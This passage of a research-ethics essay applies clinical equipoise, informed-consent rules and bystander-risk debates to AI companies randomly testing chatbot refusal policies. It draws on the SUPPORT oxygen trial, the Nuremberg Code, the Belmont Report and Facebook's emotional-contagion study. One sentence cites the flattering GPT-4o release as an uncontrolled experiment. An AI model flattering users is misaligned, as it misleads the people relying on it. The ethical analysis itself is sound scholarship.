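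They also think that clinical equipoise gets its appeal from a much weaker rule, that researchers should run a trial only if they don't already know the answer. Take a new antidepressant that nobody has compared with a placebo, or dummy pill. The question is open, but doctors already have drugs that work, so Freedman's rule forbids giving anyone the placebo. Miller and Brody would allow it. Depression often comes and goes by itself, so if researchers only compared the new drug with an old one and got similar results, they couldn't tell whether both drugs had worked or neither had.

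Defenders of clinical equipoise let researchers perform biopsies or lumbar punctures that won't help the patient if the knowledge is worth the risk. Miller and Brody find this inconsistent. They imagine two studies that leave depressed people untreated for six weeks, one to scan their brains and one to test a drug against a placebo. The risk of going untreated is the same in both, but the defenders' rules could permit the brain study and would forbid the drug trial.

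Miller and Brody's alternative is *non-exploitation*. Researchers may expose people to some risk for the benefit of others only if they ask a valuable question, use sound methods, keep the risks reasonable, choose participants fairly, get their consent, and submit the plan to independent review. Miller and Brody concede that their account of exploitation is underdeveloped.

Alex John London, a philosopher, rejects both positions. If the equipoise rule comes from a doctor's duty to an individual patient, London argues, then the doctor's own opinion has to count, and Freedman's rule reduces to Fried's. London considers Fried's rule paternalistic. Suppose one specialist recommends treatment A and warns against B, while another advises the reverse. The patient reads up and learns that the whole field is split this way. Neither specialist is unsure, so by Fried's test neither may offer a trial.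 But a patient with no reason to trust one over the other can only pick between them at random, and might as well do so in a trial that will help later patients.

London objects that Miller and Brody weigh participants' welfare against knowledge without explaining how to measure the knowledge or how much harm it can justify. Two reviewers could apply their rules to the same study and reach opposite conclusions.

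London starts instead from what members of a society owe one another as equals. Everyone has certain basic interests, such as being able to think, make decisions and form relationships, whatever else they want from life. Researchers may ask people to give up time or put up with discomfort, but they must give participants' basic interests the same weight as everyone else's. In practice this leads to two requirements:

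- If a participant is ill, every treatment that the trial might assign must be one that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for that particular person.
- Any extra risk that comes purely from the research must be no greater than society accepts in comparable activities, perhaps volunteer firefighting.

London admits that the comparison with other activities needs more work. The requirement about treatment resembles clinical equipoise, except that researchers have to apply it to each participant separately rather than to a whole group of patients.

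### Two oxygen levels within normal care

Very premature babies often need extra oxygen. Too much can damage the retina and cause blindness, while too little can damage the brain or kill. Doctors have argued about the right amount since the 1950s, when trials linked high oxygen to blindness and hospitals cut back sharply. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), nurses in one of those trials were so sure low oxygen would kill babies that some turned the oxygen on at night and off again in the morning. The trials seemed to prove them wrong, but critics later found that the early research had ignored deaths on the first day of life. A 1973 analysis estimated that the cutbacks may have caused about 16 deaths for each baby whose sight they saved.

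The American SUPPORT trial, which enrolled babies from 2005 to 2009, tried to find a better balance. The researchers described normal practice at the participating hospitals as keeping blood oxygen between 85% and 95%, and compared the two ends of that range. In *Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2010), the SUPPORT Study Group reported on 1,316 babies born after 24 to 27 weeks of pregnancy. The researchers altered the monitors so staff wouldn't know which group a baby was in. A displayed reading of 90% meant an actual reading of 87% in the lower group and 93% in the higher group.

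| Result | Lower oxygen (85–89%) | Higher oxygen (91–95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Died before leaving hospital | 130 of 654 (19.9%) | 107 of 662 (16.2%) |
| Severe eye disease, among survivors with a known result | 41 of 475 (8.6%) | 91 of 509 (17.9%) |
| Death or severe eye disease | 28.3% | 32.1% |

If babies in the lower-oxygen group had died at the higher-oxygen group's rate, about 106 of them would have died instead of 130. Researchers running similar trials in Britain, Australia and New Zealand pooled their data with SUPPORT's and also found more deaths with lower oxygen, and the British and Australian trials stopped early. Across all five trials of this kind, the death rates were 19.9% with lower oxygen and 17.1% with higher.

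SUPPORT looks justified by Freedman's test. Doctors disagreed about how much oxygen to give, and more of them were coming to favour lower levels to protect babies' sight. The results gave them a strong reason not to. Without the trial, hospitals might have adopted the lower range and never learned that it increased deaths.

The controversy was about what the researchers had told parents. Their consent form template said that all the treatments were "standard of care", so there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby". In March 2013, HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) ruled that the forms broke federal rules by failing to describe the risks of blindness, brain damage and death. The researchers, many bioethicists and the editor of the journal that published the results defended the forms. They argued that both groups had received normal care, so nobody could have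 foreseen an added risk. *Comparative effectiveness research*, an article about what to do when experts disagree about risks, also reports the argument that no evidence at the time showed a difference in survival within the range.

OHRP (2013) replied in a second letter that it had never objected to the trial's design. It agreed that recent studies had found no difference in deaths, but many doctors still worried about low oxygen, and this worry was a core reason for the trial. OHRP also pointed out that the normal range across a profession is wider than the range any one baby would normally get. One participating hospital usually kept babies' oxygen saturation between 88% and 94%. Outside the trial, a baby there had little chance of being kept between 85% and 88%, but joining raised that chance to more than 25%.

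Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016), in *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, went further and argued that the lower range wasn't normal care. They looked at 14 intensive care units in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. Some allowed oxygen to fall to 85% or lower, but all set an upper limit of at least 92%, and babies usually ended up near or above the top of the intended range. Unlike SUPPORT in its lower group, none of the units tried to keep babies below 90%. Surveys and studies covering more than 100 units showed the same, with one exception from the early 1990s. The higher range, by contrast, was close to what babies normally received. Two of the six authors worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had criticized the trial, but their evidence on normal care comes from published research.

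OHRP and Cortés-Puch and colleagues have the better argument on the narrow question of risk. Two treatments can both be normal and still carry different risks. Moving someone from the middle of a range to one end can change their risk, even if nobody yet knows in which direction. HHS suspended enforcement in 2013 while it worked on guidance for such trials, and closed the case in May 2025.

An AI company could repeat the mistake by concluding that, because answering and refusing are both normal practice, comparing them adds no risk. Chatbots already vary in what they refuse, and Cantor and colleagues found them much more likely to answer high-risk suicide questions through APIs than in apps. Suppose a company's chatbot now gives the painkiller figure in 40% of conversations, and a test has one arm that always gives it and one that never does. The test changes the risk for people in both arms.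 A person in crisis assigned to the first arm goes from a 40% chance of getting the figure to 100%, and a parent assigned to the second goes from 40% to zero.

### What an AI company owes its users

Fried and Freedman both start from a doctor's duty to the patient. An AI company doesn't examine its users, often doesn't know who they are, and typically warns them not to treat its replies as medical advice. It could argue it is more like the publisher of a medical handbook, who must not print false doses but has no duty to look after each reader.

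The comparison with a publisher is weak, though, because a handbook is the same for every reader, while a chatbot writes its reply for one person, using what that person has told it. The user may also have nobody else to ask at the time. A closer comparison is someone who answers a poison line, who isn't the caller's doctor either. It would still be wrong for them to decide at random whether to tell a parent how serious an overdose is. The company's duty probably lies somewhere between the publisher's and the poison line worker's, and it grows as the company encourages people to rely on its product for questions about health.

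Even if a company owed its users much less than a doctor owes patients, it would not be free to experiment on them at will. Miller and Brody deny that researchers have a doctor's duties, but they still require consent, reasonable risk and independent review. OHRP describes a trade in which society excuses researchers from doing what is best for each participant, and researchers in return must tell participants how the study might change their risks. A company that tested users without telling them would be claiming the exemption without meeting that obligation.

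Randomizing refusals is in one respect easier to justify than randomizing medicines. Miller and Brody object to a doctor choosing treatment by coin toss because the coin replaces a judgment about an individual patient. If a company refuses every painkiller question by rule, nobody is making such a judgment. But many chatbots adjust their replies to the conversation, for example when a user mentions a child or sounds desperate. A test that overrides these adjustments would take away some of the individual attention users were getting.

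### Which experts, and which users

Under Fried's test, whether an experiment is justified depends on what the person approving it believes. A safety manager who wrote the refusal rule presumably believes in it and so couldn't approve testing a looser one, but a colleague with no opinion could, at least until the first results gave them one.

Freedman's test requires a community of experts, and it isn't obvious who belongs to it for the painkiller question. Toxicologists know which doses are dangerous. Staff on poison lines know how frightened parents react to a number, suicide researchers know more about how people in crisis might use one, and AI safety staff know how people disguise their intentions. Each of these groups could be unanimous and still disagree with the others. The company's own staff belong in the discussion, but their employer has a stake in the result, so disagreement among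 them can't substitute for disagreement in the wider community. The thirteen clinicians in Cantor and colleagues' study rated how risky a direct answer would be, but we can't infer from those ratings whether they thought refusing was better.

Even if these experts split over whether to give the figure or refuse, Freedman's test could still rule out the trial. It requires equipoise between every arm, so he would exclude an arm that experts consider inferior. They might well agree that a third reply is better than both. It could ask whether anyone has swallowed the pills, give the number of a poison line and tell the user to call now without waiting for symptoms. If they do agree, the company should test different versions of that reply instead of comparing a bare figure with a bare refusal.

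The trial would also have to produce evidence that could change experts' minds. When serious harm is rare, that can require hundreds of thousands of users, and the company would have to find out what happened to them. A two-week test that counts thumbs-up ratings can't produce such evidence, especially since users sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them. By Freedman's standard, such a test would be unethical even if the experts were evenly split.

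Under Miller and Brody's test, expert disagreement matters less than whether the company is taking advantage of people. They might accept a small risk to informed volunteers, but users who don't know about the experiment haven't agreed to any risk, and neither has a partner whom one of them poisons. Who benefits also matters. If the company keeps the results to itself, its users bear the risk and other companies' users don't benefit from what it learns.

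London's test seems the hardest for the looser arm to pass. Hardly any expert would recommend giving the figure to someone known to be planning an overdose, so the company may not assign that person to the looser arm, however divided experts are about painkiller questions in general. Freedman's account also allows that equipoise no longer holds for a subgroup if researchers can identify it and the evidence for it is already convincing. So a company that has grounds for a trial in the whole category must still exclude users who show signs of crisis.

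Some people in crisis show no signs. In the earlier example, 1 in 100 people who ask are in crisis, and the answer kills 1 in 100 of those. Among 10,000 users, 100 are in crisis. If the company spots and excludes 80 of them, 20 remain in the trial. The average risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50,000, but each of the 20 still faces a risk of 1 in 100.

For these 20 people, the uncertainty differs from that in SUPPORT, where no one could have said which babies would do better on lower oxygen. With the painkiller question, experts may be nearly certain what is best for the parent and what is best for the person in crisis, but not know which of them is asking. The user does know. The company could learn from a trial how many users of each kind there are and what happens to them on average, but it could often learn more about a particular user by asking. Freedman's remark about the laboratory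 applies here. If the company could easily check for signs of danger, it can't create equipoise by choosing not to look.

To find more of the 20, the company might have to search old conversations, and many parents would object to a chatbot searching their history because they asked about a medicine.

### Disagreements that harm rates can't settle

Whether a safer answer is worth that loss of privacy is a question about values, and trials have trouble with such questions even in medicine. SUPPORT's main measure counted a death and a case of severe eye disease as equally bad. By that measure the two groups didn't differ significantly, because lower oxygen led to more deaths but less eye disease. The researchers estimated that there was about one extra death for every two cases of severe eye disease prevented. Most people would call that a bad exchange, but their judgment depends on how much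 worse they think it is to die than to risk losing one's sight, which the trial couldn't tell them.

A perfect trial of the painkiller question might show that, for every 10,000 answers, 40 poisoned children reach hospital sooner and one more adult dies of an overdose. That would settle experts' disagreement about those rates, but they would still have to decide how many quicker admissions outweigh a death, which is the choice of c in the expected-harm calculation. Some might also think a company is more to blame for a death that its answer helped to cause than for one that followed a refusal.

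With other kinds of request, more of the disagreement is about values. If a user asks a chatbot to guess from a colleague's posts whether the colleague is gay, a trial could count how often users went on to harass someone. But many people would say the chatbot had wronged the colleague by guessing, even if the user told nobody. If an adult asks how to fast for ten days, a trial could measure injuries without settling whether adults are entitled to take that risk. If someone asks for a joke about a religion, a trial could measure how many readers it upsets, but people would still disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to refuse.

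Disagreements often mix facts and values. Someone who thinks it paternalistic to refuse the fasting question may also believe that refusals don't protect anyone, and a trial could show that belief is false. Before running one, a company could ask each side what result would change its mind. A trial could help if the people who favour refusing would change their position once the injury rate proved low enough. If no result would change anyone's mind, the trial can't end the disagreement, and Freedman's reason for putting people at risk no longer applies.

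John Stuart Mill considered a question similar to the painkiller one in *On Liberty* (1859). He opposed a ban on selling poisons because they have innocent as well as criminal uses. The law could require a label, since no buyer could want to be unaware of the danger, and it could make the seller record the buyer's name and purpose. Mill would give up some privacy to avoid paternalism. A user today might prefer that a chatbot refuse questions about overdoses rather than keep a list of everyone who asks them, and counting poisonings wouldn't show whether Mill or the user was right.

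### Can experience test values?

Mill did believe that people could learn about values from experience. He defended "experiments of living", in which people try different ways of life to find out what they are worth. In a 1991 essay, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses Mill's own life to explain how this could work. Mill's father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about. He realized that he wouldn't, and sank into a depression. Poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him recover. Anderson treats the episode as evidence against Bentham's theory, because Mill had lived by it about as fully as anyone could, it had made him miserable, and he could explain why only by replacing it with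 a richer account of what is good.

The American philosopher John Dewey argued more generally that to judge something good is partly to predict that people who act on the judgment will still accept it after living with the consequences. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he uses a comic story by Charles Lamb in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down a house whenever they want more. They may be right that roast pork is good, but they can't judge whether it is worth having without considering the houses they burn to get it.

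On this view, people can also learn to value or dislike a refusal policy by living under it. Suppose a company hesitates to have its chatbot ask "Has someone taken these?" before it answers a question about medicines, because asking seems intrusive. After some months, users might say that the question reassured them, or that they had stopped asking about medicines because they felt watched. Either finding would be relevant to whether the question is paternalistic and to how many people it protects. Users might also notice drawbacks that the company had not thought of.

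An old objection, usually traced to David Hume, is that no description of how people react can by itself show how they ought to be treated. For example, people who no longer mind being watched may have lowered their expectations. Dewey and Anderson could reply that nobody has a better standard than the judgment people reach after experience and reflection, and that further experience can correct it. This reply is fair when the people judging a policy are the ones who suffered its bad effects, but it is much weaker for the painkiller question because the person worst affected may be dead.

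An A/B test is also a poor substitute for Mill's experience. He lived by Bentham's theory for years and knew the alternatives. A user in a looser arm may get a single reply and never learn that other people got a different one, so the user can't compare the two policies. Users who knew about both and had time to try them could judge much better.

Testing some values would mean doing the thing in dispute. To find out whether people mind a chatbot revealing their home addresses to strangers, a company would have to reveal some addresses. If that is wrong, the company will have wronged those people before it finds out.

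Mill limited experiments of living to people who chose to try them, and he required that they not injure anyone else. A trial arm in which the AI answers the painkiller question more freely could break both conditions, since its users wouldn't know they were in an experiment and one of them might use the answer to poison somebody.

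## Informed consent, and the people who cannot give it

In medical research, the counterpart to Mill's condition that people choose their own experiments is *informed consent*, which is voluntary agreement to take part, given with an understanding of what the researchers will do and what could go wrong. Requiring it respects people's autonomy, including their right to decide which risks they take for someone else's benefit. It also protects them from harm, because they often know things about themselves that the researchers don't. Finally, it preserves trust, because if hospitals ran secret trials, some patients would stay away, including many who would never have been in a trial.

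The same reasons apply to chatbots. Given the choice, the parent could tell the company that this is no time for an experiment. And if users learned that a chatbot sometimes withheld medical answers at random, they might stop asking it about medicines even when it would have given a useful answer.

After the Second World War, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its judgment set out ten conditions for experiments on people, which became *The Nuremberg Code* (1949). The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Researchers must explain the experiment's purpose, length and methods, and any hazards they can reasonably expect. Whoever runs the experiment is personally responsible for ensuring that consent is genuine, and subjects must be free to stop.

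Even if the subjects have agreed, researchers may proceed only if they have no other way to get the knowledge and no prior reason to believe that someone will die or suffer a disabling injury. (The judges made a possible exception to the second condition for researchers who experiment on themselves.) A company that refuses the painkiller question because it expects some answers to lead to deaths seems to have such a reason. A strict reading would also forbid many trials of cancer drugs, whose side effects kill some patients, but patients in those trials at least stand to benefit and have accepted the risk.

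US rules are based on the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 (reproduced in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*). Bird and colleagues apply its three principles to autonomous experiments. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It suggested that researchers disclose whatever a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. This may be more than a patient wants to know about ordinary care, because a volunteer is taking a risk they don't need to take. Researchers must also check that people have understood, more carefully as the risk grows, and they must not pressure anyone, for example by threatening to withdraw health services.

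### Terms of service as consent

An AI company could argue that its users have already agreed by accepting terms of service that mention research or product improvement. We can compare such terms with the Common Rule, the US regulation that puts the Belmont principles into practice. The rule mostly binds federally funded research, but HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) describes in detail what adequate consent involves.

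Suppose the parent accepted the terms two years ago to get help with a cover letter. Under the Common Rule, a consent form has to open with the main reasons for and against taking part, then explain the study's purpose, procedures, length and foreseeable risks. Terms of service are long and general, and the ones the parent accepted couldn't have described a test that didn't exist yet. The parent had no reason to think about poisoning then and no opportunity to ask questions. The rule also prohibits consent forms from releasing researchers from liability for negligence, whereas terms of service commonly limit the company's liability.

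It is less clear whether the parent agreed freely. Participants must be able to refuse or quit without losing benefits they are otherwise entitled to. Anyone who rejects the terms loses access to the chatbot, but the company could reply that nobody was entitled to it. That reply is weaker when the user is a paying subscriber, or when the company has encouraged people to bring it their health questions.

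Testing two button colours on users is acceptable because it is harmless, and few users would object if a company relied on its terms of service to do it. The test would be just as acceptable if the terms never mentioned it. A user's agreement to those terms does almost nothing to justify a test that could hurt someone.

### When researchers may do without consent

The Common Rule lets an institutional review board, a committee that approves research in advance, waive consent if it finds that

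- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- researchers who use identifiable data could not practicably do without the identifying details;
- the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare;
- participants will get relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. Accidents kill about 1 in 1,500 Americans a year, or roughly 1 in 550,000 a day. In the earlier example, each reply that gave out the painkiller figure carried an average risk of death of 1 in 10,000, equal to the risk from nearly two months of accidents. For a person in crisis, the risk was 1 in 100. If refusing the question prevents deaths, then answering it adds a risk that users would not otherwise face. The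 company might object that the figure is a web search away, so daily life already includes this risk, but then it would need to explain why it refuses the question at all.

A stricter arm, in which the AI refuses more, has a better chance of qualifying. If the AI withholds a joke about a religion, a board could easily find the risk minimal. If it withholds the painkiller figure, the board would want to know what the parent gets instead. A reply that tells the parent to phone a poison line at once may be at least as safe as the figure, but a bare "I can't help with that" could delay treatment.

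The company would also have to show that asking for consent is impracticable. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a thesis about testing technology outside the laboratory, points out that police who try out sensors on a busy street can hardly identify everyone who walks past, but that an online platform can, at least in theory, control exactly which accounts an experiment affects. The thesis quotes the political scientists Peter Hatemi and Rose McDermott: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." A chatbot company could show every user a notice, so its better argument against doing so is that the notice might spoil the results.

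Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers for that reason and tell them the truth afterwards, which is called debriefing. Trott writes in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that researchers can typically do this only when the study poses no physical or psychological risk, its value is high and debriefing follows immediately. The Common Rule exempts some deceptive studies from its requirements, but only if the tasks are brief and harmless, such as an online game, and the participants are adults who agreed beforehand that researchers might mislead them.

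Leaving something out is less serious than lying. The Belmont commission accepted incomplete disclosure if it is truly necessary, hides no more than minimal risk, and comes with a plan for debriefing where appropriate. Even then, researchers must answer direct questions truthfully. A test that makes a chatbot refuse more often could meet these conditions for low-stakes requests. But if the chatbot attributes a randomly assigned refusal to "my policy", it misleads the user. It should be able to explain why it answered the same question yesterday if the user asks, so the company would have to tell it about the test.

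A looser arm that gave users the painkiller figure would fail the condition about concealed risks. Debriefing would also come too late for someone who had already taken the pills, and the company might be unable to reach an anonymous user.

The remaining exception is for emergencies. In a trial of a treatment for cardiac arrest, for example, the patient is unconscious and treatment has to start before any relative can arrive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a "narrow exception" for such cases in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996). The current conditions are in *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and they must stand to benefit directly. Researchers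 must try to reach relatives while the treatment could still work, and tell the patient about the study as soon as feasible. They also have to consult the communities patients will come from, publicize the plan and its risks beforehand and the results afterwards, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data.

One trial under this exception tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on patients in haemorrhagic shock. According to Relias Media's *You can’t do emergency research in a vacuum*, the investigators first ran a public campaign with newspaper notices, advertisements and local television coverage. Some bioethicists still objected because patients kept receiving the substitute in hospital, where real blood was available.

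The exception doesn't apply to the parent with the painkiller question, because the parent can read, type and say no, and doctors have an effective antidote to paracetamol if treatment starts early. A person in crisis can usually answer a question too, and would not benefit directly from learning a dangerous dose. The exception fits better if users say they have already taken an overdose and are becoming confused, because they may be unable to read a consent form. If experts disagreed about which of two supportive replies would get more of these users to hospital, a company could make a case for comparing the replies without consent.

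Community consultation could help with any test of refusals. A company could describe its plan to parents' groups, poison line staff and people who have survived suicide attempts. But consulting people isn't the same as getting their permission. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, notes that the FDA expects researchers to consider what communities tell them but doesn't require them to act on it. Steel thinks this is usually enough, because researchers in a democracy already have the community's permission if they follow its laws. That argument is less convincing for tests of refusals, because legislators have seldom considered them.

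### Minors and users in crisis

The Belmont commission held that people who are less able to make their own decisions are entitled to protection, which may mean leaving them out of risky research. It also held that researchers should still let them choose as far as they can. With children, researchers can ask a parent. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* lists two further arguments for including children: research benefits them as a group, and the knowledge can be worth the risk.

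These arguments don't work well for a 15-year-old who asks the painkiller question. Asking the parents for permission would reveal the question to them, and a teenager who foresaw this might not ask it. The benefit to teenagers as a group seems a poor reason to give one of them a figure that could kill them, especially when the company could study adults first. The company should therefore keep minors out of the arms of the experiment where the AI refuses less. Because it can't reliably tell who is under 18, some will get in anyway, and its estimate of the risk should include them. If it excludes minors, though, it may later apply to teenagers a policy it has tested only on adults.

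Consent protects adults who know their own circumstances and want to stay safe. A person planning an overdose knows their circumstances but may not, for the moment, want to be safe, so a consent form could admit the people it should keep out. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) observes that research regulations around the world set no limit on the risks consenting adults may take, yet most review committees consider some risks too high. Telling someone who seems suicidal what dose would be dangerous is surely one of those risks.

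However, crises pass, and people don't lose all ability to decide during them. Someone with recurring suicidal thoughts could choose, when they are well, how they would like a chatbot to respond next time. Their wishes might be a better guide than a safety team's guess.

### Whether consent would spoil the results

If the chatbot labels an answer "experimental", the parent may distrust it and phone a poison line, which would make the looser policy look safer than it would be without the label. The label could also lead someone who wants the figure for a bad reason to open new accounts until one is assigned the looser policy.

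Asking for consent also changes who takes part. In the earlier example, 100 of every 10,000 people who ask are in crisis, and the answer kills 1 in 100 of those. If 20% of the people in crisis agree to join the trial and 60% of everyone else does, the trial gets 20 people in crisis and 5,940 others. The expected death rate is then about 1 in 30,000 in the trial, compared with 1 in 10,000 among everyone who asks. A company that relied on the trial would release the looser policy believing it was a third as dangerous as it is.

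Researchers who say that consent would ruin a study are sometimes right. Trott concedes this to a team that secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum, but replies that being hard to run with consent doesn't make a study worth running. The researchers still have to show that its benefits outweigh its harms. The Belmont commission also warned against confusing disclosure that would invalidate a study with disclosure that would only inconvenience the investigator.

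Medical researchers often avoid the problem with labels by running double-blind trials, in which patients learn beforehand which treatments they might receive and the risks of each. A chatbot company could tell volunteers that for three months some answers about medicines will be fuller than usual and others more guarded, and that it normally withholds the fuller ones because people have used such information to harm themselves. It wouldn't need to label individual answers. But the volunteers would still differ from the people who declined.

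To get a more typical group, the company could ask for less, such as *broad consent*, in which people approve a whole category of future research. The Common Rule allows broad consent only for storing and reusing identifiable data and biological samples. By that standard, users could give broad consent for researchers to study their old conversations, but not for the company to experiment with the answers they get. The distinction makes sense because reusing a conversation mainly threatens privacy, while a new answer can also cause physical harm.

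Another option is to include everyone who doesn't opt out. This would keep many of the people a study would lose by using a consent form, though often because they never noticed the choice. Since silence isn't consent, the Common Rule would require a waiver, so an opt-out would suit only minimal-risk tests, such as withholding jokes. The rule also doesn't let a review board waive consent to reuse people's data if they have already refused broad consent. A company should likewise treat a user's refusal as final and not look for another reason to include them.

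A company could also tell users after a test ends that they were in it. Users could then complain or ask the company to delete their data, and outsiders could judge whether the test was fair. But telling users afterward would not undo any injury the test had caused. If a user had died, telling the family about the test might also mean revealing what the user had asked.

### People who never agreed to anything

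Someone who wants the painkiller figure to poison a partner may gladly join an arm of the experiment where the AI refuses less. That person's consent can't justify the risk to the partner, who hasn't consented.

Medical researchers face a similar problem in human challenge trials, in which they deliberately infect volunteers, often to test a vaccine. In 2016 some proposed a trial with the Zika virus, which can cause severe birth defects. Volunteers might have passed it on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) draw on their experience of the expert panel that assessed the proposal. According to The Hastings Center, the panel thought that such a trial could be ethical in principle but doubted that this one would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk.

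US research rules do little to protect bystanders. Seema Shah, who chaired the Zika panel, says in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook". Steel notes that the rules set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and don't require their consent. The Common Rule requires institutions to report unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", but the criteria a board uses to approve a study mention only risks to subjects. Some writers therefore question whether boards should consider bystanders at all, while others, as *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* reports, think that researchers should prevent any identifiable harm to bystanders.

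Shah and colleagues want research funders to look for two warning signs. One is a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves. The other is a contentious risk in research whose value to society depends heavily on circumstances. Funders would send proposals with both signs to a small group of reviewers, chosen from a national pool that includes ethicists, scientists and patient representatives. The group would publish its opinion. An experiment that gave some users an AI that refuses fewer questions about poisons would probably show both signs. But AI companies usually pay for their own tests, so there is usually no outside funder to insist on the review.

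A report on the proposed Zika trials concluded that the risk to bystanders must be near zero, because they generally can't know about it, protect themselves from it or consent to it. Researchers can approach this standard by isolating volunteers while they are contagious. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* adds that health authorities can genetically test nearby infections to see whether the trial strain has escaped. An AI company can't isolate users who have read an answer. If one of them later poisons somebody, investigators may be unable to tell whether the information came from the chatbot or a search engine.

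Steel concludes that requiring consent from everyone at risk would make research impossible, because nearly every study affects someone outside it, even if the effect is as minor as making parking harder. People also routinely impose small risks on strangers without asking permission, as drivers do to pedestrians. And if everyone had a veto, the vetoes could conflict.

Bystanders' interests could conflict over the painkiller question too, because the toddler is also a bystander. If answering endangers a partner and refusing endangers a toddler, a company that had to keep both risks near zero might be unable either to answer or to refuse. Somebody has to compare the two risks, and the user's consent to the test doesn't affect that comparison. The analogy with driving doesn't give the company authority to make the comparison alone. Drivers follow public rules that pedestrians have had some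 say in, whereas a company running a looser arm would itself decide how much risk to bystanders is acceptable, which is a good reason to involve independent reviewers.

### Whether every release is an experiment

A new AI system can expose users and bystanders to unknown risks even if the company never runs a test. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, describes the introduction of a new technology as a *social experiment*, because society learns about its effects by living with it. Mollen explains that van de Poel regards these experiments as uncontrolled, meaning that investigators usually can't direct them and don't hold other factors constant to isolate causes. On this view, OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o was an experiment on everyone who used it.

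Linnet Taylor makes a similar argument in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Software companies have long released unfinished products and improved them by watching how customers use them. Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case, with no formal process for considering harms beforehand, and points to students who cheat with it and lawyers who file invented citations. Much current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety, although Taylor sees them as the subjects of the experiment. Taylor wants regulators to define experimentation more broadly, to include digital and data-driven testing, and to hold those who do it accountable.

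Van de Poel's proposed conditions for social experiments include that there is no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, that use expands gradually, that developers watch for harm and can stop the experiment, and that a democratically legitimate body approves it. Mollen favours guidelines and outside oversight designed for real-world tests, because medical rules often assume that researchers can identify every participant. Mollen also argues that a reason to override one protection doesn't justify dropping the others. For example, a company with a good reason not to ask for consent may still have to let users leave the test.

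Taken literally, the idea of social experiments covers almost everything, even a new bus timetable, which has uncertain effects on people who never agreed to it. If a city needed the safeguards of a drug trial to introduce a timetable, it could hardly change anything. The Belmont commission defined research more narrowly, as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, so a treatment isn't research merely because it is new. The commission expressly left social experimentation to a later body.

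Van de Poel can exclude the bus timetable by applying the idea only to technologies whose risks and benefits people have too little experience to judge. Many changes to refusal policies would still count as experiments, including those a company makes for everyone at once. The Belmont commission would not have called such a change research, but it wanted radically new treatments to be formally studied early to find out whether they were safe. If regulators require consent and review only for deliberate tests, companies may find it easier to skip the test and release a looser policy to everyone.

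## Covert experiments by platforms and university researchers

People often object when a company makes a change for half its users and compares the two halves, even if they would have accepted the same change for everyone. Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist and legal scholar, calls this the *A/B illusion* in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). She argues that imposing an untested practice (B) on everyone exposes more people to it than comparing it with the existing practice (A), and teaches the company less because nobody is left on A for comparison.

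Facebook, the dating site OkCupid, the mental health service Koko and a team at the University of Zurich have run field experiments without asking participants for specific consent. Meyer's argument is a much stronger defense of some of these experiments than of others.

### Facebook's missing posts and OkCupid's false scores

In January 2012, Facebook spent a week altering what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that collects friends' posts. The study, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), tested whether emotions spread through text alone. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list, so no researcher read any posts. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer of the negative ones.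 Each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden from the feed on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. All the posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

About 155,000 people in each group wrote something that week. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every 10,000. Those who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones.

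These changes are tiny, and a word count can't show whether anybody felt worse or only wrote differently. Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects still matter at Facebook's scale, where this one would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day, and they connect it to public health. It is hard to accept that argument and also defend the study by saying the effect was too small to hurt anyone much or to need consent.

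An average also reveals little about the people most at risk. At the US suicide rate at the time, roughly 13 per 100,000 people a year, a group of 155,000 would have about 0.4 suicides per week. Even if hiding friends' good news had doubled that number, the study could not have detected the increase.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research". After an outcry, the journal published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* acknowledging questions about consent and the opportunity to opt out. Two of the three authors were at Cornell University and had helped design the study. Cornell's ethics board nevertheless decided the study was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

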